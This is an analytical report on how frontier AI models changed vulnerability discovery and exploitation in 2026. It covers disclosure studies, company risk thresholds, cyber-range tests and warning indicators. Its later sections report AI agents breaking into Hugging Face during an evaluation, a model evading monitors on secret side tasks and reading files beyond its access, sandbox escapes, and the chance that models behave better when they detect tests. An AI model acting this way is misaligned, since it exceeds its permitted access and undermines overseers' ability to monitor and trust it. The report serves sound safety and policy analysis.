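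The firms with access were the 12 launch partners and IBM. The main comparison is with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025. It covers October 2025 to September 2026, about six months on each side of the April launch. A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China such as Intel and Adobe, ends in May because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations in June without naming them.

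Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller, they work under different disclosure rules, and five of them account for about two thirds of the group's vulnerabilities. But Mosk found no sign that China tightened its rules around the time of the launch, and a test using a false launch date one year earlier found no effect.

Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month on top of an average of 29. High-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times, so the increase did not consist mainly of trivial bugs. Vulnerabilities credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the firms were not just publishing old reports.

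It is less certain how much of this was due to Mythos Preview. The increase through May was only about 40% relative to the large firms outside China. The Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February, the increase after the launch fell to about 63%. That estimate may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

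The increase also varied by organization. From June to September, Google averaged 671 vulnerabilities a month, up from 70 before the launch, and Microsoft averaged 592, up from 100. The Linux Foundation's figure hardly changed. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 to 719. It may have gained access in June or used other tools.

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repair. For flaws that the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) sent to software makers, the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to ship fixes for the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities.

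However, these figures cover only flaws that someone fixed or disclosed. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 more flaws a month than before, while Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. Many of the rest could be waiting for repair without appearing in Mosk's data. The study also can't show whether users installed the fixes.

### Why the exploited share fell

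Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, and the share already being exploited on the day of publication fell by about 70%. These declines don't by themselves show that defenders gained, because both shares would also fall if more vulnerabilities were published and attackers exploited the same number as before.

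Suppose a firm discloses 100 vulnerabilities a month and attackers exploit two of them. If a better tool raises disclosures to 400 a month and attackers still exploit two, the exploited share falls from 2% to 0.5%, although attackers' behavior has not changed.

This effect is large enough to explain Mosk's result. The Glasswing firms' average monthly disclosures rose about fourfold, from 29 per firm before the launch to 116 after it. If the number exploited had stayed the same, the share exploited would have fallen by 75%, more than the roughly 65% drop that Mosk estimated. The comparison is rough, because Mosk's estimate is relative to Chinese firms and adjusts for severity and type of flaw, but the data are consistent with no decline in attacks.

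Mosk reaches the same conclusion by counting exploited vulnerabilities directly. The number did not change significantly relative to the large firms outside China. Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution and calls even the decline in the share only suggestive, because just 13 firms had access. Over three months, the decline relative to Chinese firms was not statistically significant.

The unchanged number is still informative because attackers could have used the new information, and there is no evidence that they did. The extra vulnerabilities looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scoring system, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports a similar result from VulnCheck. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061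 vulnerabilities found with AI help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities.

If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Mosk did not find a fall either, but it may be too early to see one. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would take time to detect.

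The estimates are also imprecise. Mosk writes that they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. That is true for vulnerabilities exploited within three months, where the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 68% to a rise of 38%. For N-days alone, however, Mosk's standard error implies an interval that includes a doubling, running from a fall of 78% to almost a tripling.

### Google's rising counts

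Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 30, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Mascellino gives the main figures as monthly averages. The N-day row is the total minus zero-days.

| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
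| All | 10.5 | 18 | +71% |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | +38% |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 | +180% |

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a total of 141 for the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and published exploit code than discover new zero-days. However, zero-days jumped from an average of about nine a month to 22 in August, though one month isn't enough to establish a trend.

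Vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that disclosures rated high-risk by Google grew faster, from 131 to 350, but were still only about 3% of the total. Google expects both disclosures and exploitation to keep rising in the short to medium term.

Google's figures also show why the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited is a poor measure of safety. About 4,000 CVE records appeared per month in 2025 (about 48,000 in total), compared with about 7,600 per month in 2026 (more than 67,000 by late September). The monthly number of vulnerabilities that Google saw attackers exploit rose by 71%, so users faced attacks on more flaws, but the exploited share fell slightly, from about 0.26% to 0.24%, because the number of records grew faster.

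Google's increase and Mosk's flat count can both be right, because they cover different products. In Mosk's data, the Glasswing firms account for about 14% of the exploited vulnerabilities published before the launch. If the number of exploited vulnerabilities stayed flat for those firms and rose by 83% for all others, the total would rise by 71%, which is Google's figure.

They also define exploitation differently. The catalogs Mosk used list about 60 exploited vulnerabilities published in each month before April 2026, while Google counted 10.5 a month in 2025. Google may be tracking a more serious or better-documented subset, which could grow while the larger total stays flat. Mosk's count also covers only vulnerabilities published through May, so it misses most of the summer, including any that came to light in August, an unusual month in Google's data.

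The two studies may be consistent about the Glasswing firms. Google's N-day count rose to 2.8 times its 2025 level, and an increase that large would fall within Mosk's interval for N-days. If Google published its counts by vendor, researchers could check whether exploitation rose less at firms with access to the best models.

Neither study shows that AI caused the extra attacks. Google's 2026 average includes three months before Mythos Preview was announced, and Google says only that AI tools may have helped. Together, the figures support a narrower forecast, in which firms with the best models can disclose far more flaws without a matching rise in attacks on them, while attacks across all software continue to grow.

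### Who gets the best model

During Mosk's study, defenders at 13 large firms had Mythos Preview and, as far as Mosk knows, attackers did not. These were unusually good conditions for defenders. The results may not last once attackers have comparable models, and they provide little evidence about firms that Anthropic excluded.

Chinese and Russian firms could not use Mythos Preview. Chinese firms had domestic models, but the best of these scored less than half as high on ExploitBench. Chinese and Russian firms' combined disclosures still rose after the launch, from 157 to 193 a month. Relative to them, the firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control imposed by a company instead of a government.

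Outside researchers were also excluded. Many earn rewards for finding flaws in large firms' products, and now had to compete with those firms' own AI searches. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

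Some of the benefit therefore seems to have spread to firms without the model, but the effect per researcher is small. Researchers who had worked mostly on the Glasswing firms' code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may have begun in 2025, before the launch. Researchers also reported more flaws in Chinese code, but that estimate is based on very few people.

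Excluding a firm can harm people far beyond its own country. The exploited Chinese vulnerabilities in Mosk's data are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers gather into large networks of infected devices. They can use these networks against targets anywhere, including the customers of firms that had access. The median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 175 days for the Chinese vulnerabilities and zero days for those of the Glasswing firms. Any harm from the exclusion could therefore take many months to appear in the data.

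If everyone had been given the model at once, attackers could have used it before defenders had repaired anything. The National Academies think controlled access can slow the spread of offensive abilities but is unlikely to work for long. Its value depends on how many fixes reach users before attackers catch up. Large firms with automatic updates can make good use of even a few months, but organizations with old equipment gain much less from the delay. A firm without access has to find its flaws with weaker tools before attackers get stronger ones.

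## Indicators: what would signal dangerous capability

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only if its developer recognizes the danger before releasing it. A good indicator changes before the harm occurs, is hard to game, and has a threshold at which someone has agreed to act. The number of hospitals shut down by AI-run attacks would be hard to fake, but it would rise only after the harm had occurred. A benchmark score is available earlier, but a developer can raise it by training on similar tasks or lower it by limiting how many tokens the model can use.

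The threshold also has to be well below the dangerous level, because people need time to respond. Suppose a company considers a 50% time horizon of eight hours dangerous, and horizons double every 4.7 months. An alert at four hours would then give 4.7 months of warning. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. A similar jump in time horizons would take a model from just below four hours to about 11, past both levels at once. To give warning before such a jump, the alert would have to be set a little below three hours, or below two if the company also needed three months to prepare.

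Setting the alert that low would cause more false alarms, and each could delay a model that would have helped defenders. Safety margins are also hard to measure. Anthropic's first safety policy called for a margin based on a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it did not design its tests in one domain to establish that margin, so it relied on rough predictions.

### Leading and lagging indicators

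Controlled tests are leading indicators because a developer can run them before releasing a model. CVE counts and observed attacks lag because they change only after people have used the model. Disclosure deadlines can delay CVE counts by up to another 90 days, so flaws reported when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 could stay out of the public catalog until July.

Shorter deadlines will reduce this delay, but the change will temporarily distort the count. Suppose a finder sends 100 reports a month and publishes each flaw at its deadline, which falls from 90 days to 30 for reports made from January 2027. The flaws reported in November and January will both appear in February, and those reported in December and February will both appear in March. The public count will double to 200 for those two months, even though the finder's discovery rate has not changed. Forecasters can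 avoid this error by counting flaws by report date, if finders publish it.

Attack counts take even longer, because an attack has to happen, someone has to detect it, and investigators have to find evidence that AI was involved. Forecasters still need these counts, because tests can't show whether attackers use the abilities that models have.

### Company thresholds

Most large AI developers have published frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, compares these frameworks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and finds two common thresholds for cyberattacks. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack by itself. The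 Forum concedes that "significant" has no agreed meaning, so each developer must use its own judgment. It also notes that the frameworks generally don't cover help to highly skilled attackers, who may be able to do the most damage.

The following table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. It also uses the companies' announcements about particular models.

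| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | two levels, High and Critical | "Cyber uplift level 1" | none in the scaling policy; a separate compliance framework has tiers |
| Evidence | tests and expert assessments | "early warning" tests and expert assessments | tests published with each major model |
| Action | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | a reviewed argument for safety before release, and protection against theft of the model | safeguards on the public version; only vetted users get the less restricted one |
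| Models judged to meet it | GPT-5.6 Sol: High. Astra: Critical not ruled out | the framework names none | "Mythos-class" models pose significant risks |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the most specific threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then unreleased. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results, and it paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

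Acting whenever danger can't be ruled out causes more false alarms than waiting for proof, but misses fewer dangerous models. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or what makes a system hardened. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that reviews AI companies' safety practices, found that such indicators were mostly qualitative and had no clear link to particular tests or scores.

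Google's threshold is vaguer. A model reaches it by giving attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale," compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets lower alert thresholds, which trigger a closer assessment before a model becomes dangerous. Google may also consider whether rivals already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for estimating how much harm one more release would add, but it means a careless competitor can make a release easier to justify even though the model is just as capable.

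For cyber risks, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model outside the company. OpenAI's rules for Critical models also apply during development. This difference matters because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

Anthropic's scaling policy now has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still listed a cyberattack threshold for Anthropic, covering attacks that used new chains of zero-days, complex malware or large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Anthropic rewrote the policy 11 days later. Anthropic says its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with a California law, covers cyber offense with a tiered system.

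In June, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos-class models "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks." Its scaling policy has no cyber threshold, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports cyber tests separately from the tests the policy requires. Anthropic evidently didn't need such a threshold to act, since it had already restricted Mythos Preview in April. But without one, outsiders have less basis for predicting what would make Anthropic restrict the next model.

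Meta's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, sets a threshold for models that can automatically find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them." Judging whether a model meets it requires data on how quickly defenders find and patch such flaws, as well as a test of the model. If maintainers became slower, a model could cross the threshold without improving.

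A threshold can also be numerical. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers developers sample wording under which a model counts as dangerous once it can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company would have to protect it against theft by most attackers. Before releasing it, the company would have to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

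Outsiders could check this threshold, but the result would depend on the token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex would fall below it with two million tokens per task and exceed it with ten million. METR calls for testers to get the best performance they can out of a model, which favors the larger budget. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold would have a reason to choose the smaller one, so the threshold should specify the budget.

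### Simulated attacks

AISI uses two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each exercise tests only a few skills. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks of this kind. The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, is more realistic. The model starts with access to one part of a company's network and has to combine many skills to take control of all of it.

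AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version it tested completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The seven incomplete attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. The overall average is therefore a poor measure of the most important change, which was that some attempts now reached the end. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

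A real attacker might not get ten attempts. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since solved the better-defended Zero Energy range, so the April caveat is much less reassuring about November's models.

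By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference between three and six successes could easily be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A model can become more dangerous without a new name or launch, so a developer that tests only before the first release could miss the change.

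Results also depend on the token budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which required no technical skill, improved results by up to 59%. With 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the cyber range The Last Ones. A 59% improvement would bring that to about 15.6, close to the 16 that AISI later reported. The human benchmark is uncertain too, since the study estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for the range and AISI later estimated 20.

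Another problem is saturation, which occurs when the best models score too close to a test's maximum for their scores to distinguish them. Suppose one model has a time horizon of 16 hours and another has 64, and the odds of success halve each time task length doubles.

| Task length | 16-hour model | 64-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 98% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 80% |

On 50 one-hour tasks, the stronger model would solve about two more than the weaker one, a difference that could easily be chance. On 50 sixteen-hour tasks, it would solve about 15 more. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May, AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Both models had scored near 100% on AISI's tasks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just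 four months ago* reports that by August, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones as well.

A saturated test still shows that a model has passed a certain level, so it can serve as an alarm. It can't show how far past that level the model is, which a developer needs to know when choosing safeguards.

### What novices can do

RAND's work shows how quickly an indicator can become outdated. RAND measured how much AI helps people who can't hack by giving novices and more technical users the best chatbots of August 2025 and up to eight hours to solve hacking challenges. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

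RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and intervened mainly when a program got stuck.

The retest included no novices, so the conclusion that novices could do the same is an inference, though a plausible one because the researchers contributed so little. RAND also saw one model save time by building on progress that a different model had left on the target. This may have inflated some results, but it also suggests that agents could exploit computers that defenders have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack.

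The first experiment tested whether a chatbot could make a person better at hacking, and the second tested whether a person was needed at all. Many company frameworks have separate thresholds for helping novices and for autonomous attacks. An agent that can carry out an attack after one ordinary request meets both thresholds, so testing the agent alone can give an early warning that novices could use it to attack. Studies with people take much longer to organize, so their results may describe models that few people still use.

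### The first criminal zero-day linked to AI

In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes this as the first such case Google had identified. The flaw let the attackers get around two-factor authentication, the extra login step that many services require, in a popular open-source program. They planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by discovering it.

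The attribution to AI was based on the code, which had unusually thorough comments, a made-up severity score for the flaw, and a style common in AI-written programs, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*. The made-up score is the most persuasive clue, because a criminal writing a private tool has little reason to include a severity rating.

These clues are better evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw. Suppose they appear in 95% of exploits for flaws that AI found and 80% of exploits for flaws that people found, because criminals use AI to write most of their code. Seeing the clues would then raise the odds that AI found the flaw by only about a fifth. The flaw itself is slightly better evidence that AI found it, because it came from a hidden assumption in the login process, a kind of error that conventional tools often miss and AI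 models are getting better at finding.

Attackers can also easily remove such clues, for example by deleting the comments, so a future count of AI-built exploits could fall because criminals have become more careful. John Hultquist of Google told Axios that there were probably many more AI-linked zero-days for each one Google could trace, but nobody can estimate that ratio from one case. The report is good evidence that criminals had begun to use AI this way by May, but it gives little indication of how often they did.

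### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on an unreleased model other than Astra broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI first announced that a model might be Critical, its highest cyber risk level, on August 7.

The break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI had set the threshold too high, since breaking into one company falls short of exploiting many hardened critical systems. But the threshold covers only what a model can do, and the break-in also depended on what the model tried without being asked and how well OpenAI had isolated it. A less capable model that ignores its limits may therefore cause harm sooner than a more capable one that respects them.

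OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to the incident and to the finding about Astra. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

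When the new system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is one of the best indicators described here because it can detect misbehavior in time to stop it and is tied to a specific response. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also plans to revise its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this process was already under way in August.

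Monitoring works only if models can't hide what they are doing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have had access to. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity, but it had already raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cyber evaluations.

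*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities but less likely to escape its sandbox in controlled tests. This is encouraging, but a model that detected the tests might also behave better in them than elsewhere.

### Testing the indicators on the past

Some of today's thresholds would have produced a false alarm in 2016. The Frontier Model Forum finds that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major warning sign, and that most also watch for attacks carried out without human help. The machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge showed both abilities, but only against small programs on a simplified operating system. They would not have met OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires hardened, real-world targets. They probably would not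 have met METR's threshold either, since they exploited only 24% of the programs, although nobody recorded how long experts would have needed.

Several tests showed warning signs before April 2026. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on one capture-the-flag test rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High level. The average number of steps that the best model completed on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens rose almost sixfold in the 18 months to February 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex had also passed METR's eight-hour threshold with the same token budget per task.

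In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported a "distinct capability ceiling" in tests of models available by the end of January. The models solved easier challenges quickly, but they consistently failed those that required long plans and seldom recovered from their own errors. This may have been accurate for those models, but Mythos Preview went well past that ceiling two months later.

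By late 2025, the leading indicators therefore justified preparing for more capable models, but they did not predict the month or the size of the jump. The lagging indicators gave no comparable warning. CVE records rose sharply only in April, and Google reported the criminal zero-day in May. No staged test of exploits against a hardened browser engine existed until ExploitBench, which appeared after Mythos Preview.

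Even a perfectly timed warning would have had a limited effect, because the companies' thresholds mainly lead to restrictions on their own models. They don't commit anyone to pay maintainers, review more reports or install patches faster. An indicator meant to protect users should trigger those actions too, and do so early, because hiring and training people takes months.

The following table lists the main indicators, starting with those that can give the earliest warning.

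| Indicator | What it measures | Lag | Main weakness | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hacking exercises | separate attack skills | none if run before release | saturation | 73% solved (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Cyber ranges | whole attacks on simulated networks | none if run before release | few ranges, and simpler than real networks | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest range in every completed run (November 2026) |
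| Time horizon | length of task a model can complete | weeks | depends on token budget and estimates of human time | doubled every 4.7 months up to February 2026; later models beat the trend |
| Exploit tests on recent flaws | ability to attack hardened software | months, while testers collect new flaws | some flaws may not be exploitable | 39.0% (GPT-6 Astra, on flaws from June to August 2026) |
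| Company threshold decisions | a developer's overall judgment of danger | days to weeks after testing | vague wording and conflicts of interest | Critical level not ruled out for Astra (August 2026) |
| Incidents during testing | whether models exceed their limits | minutes for the developer, weeks or more for the public | depends on monitoring and honest disclosure | Hugging Face break-in (July 2026) |
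| Novice tests | what unskilled people can do with AI | months | targets don't fight back | an agent solved every challenge in under an hour (models of April 2026) |
| Open-weight lag | how soon anyone can run a similar model without safeguards | known only after an open-weight release | differs between abilities | about 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| CVE records | disclosed flaws | up to 90 days or more | changes in cataloging and deadlines | over 100,000 in 2026 by November 13 |
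| Exploited vulnerabilities | flaws that attackers use | weeks to years | misses undetected attacks and doesn't show whether AI helped | 18 a month in January to August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025 (Google's count) |
| Zero-days linked to AI | criminals' use of AI | months | attackers can remove the clues | first criminal case reported in May 2026 |
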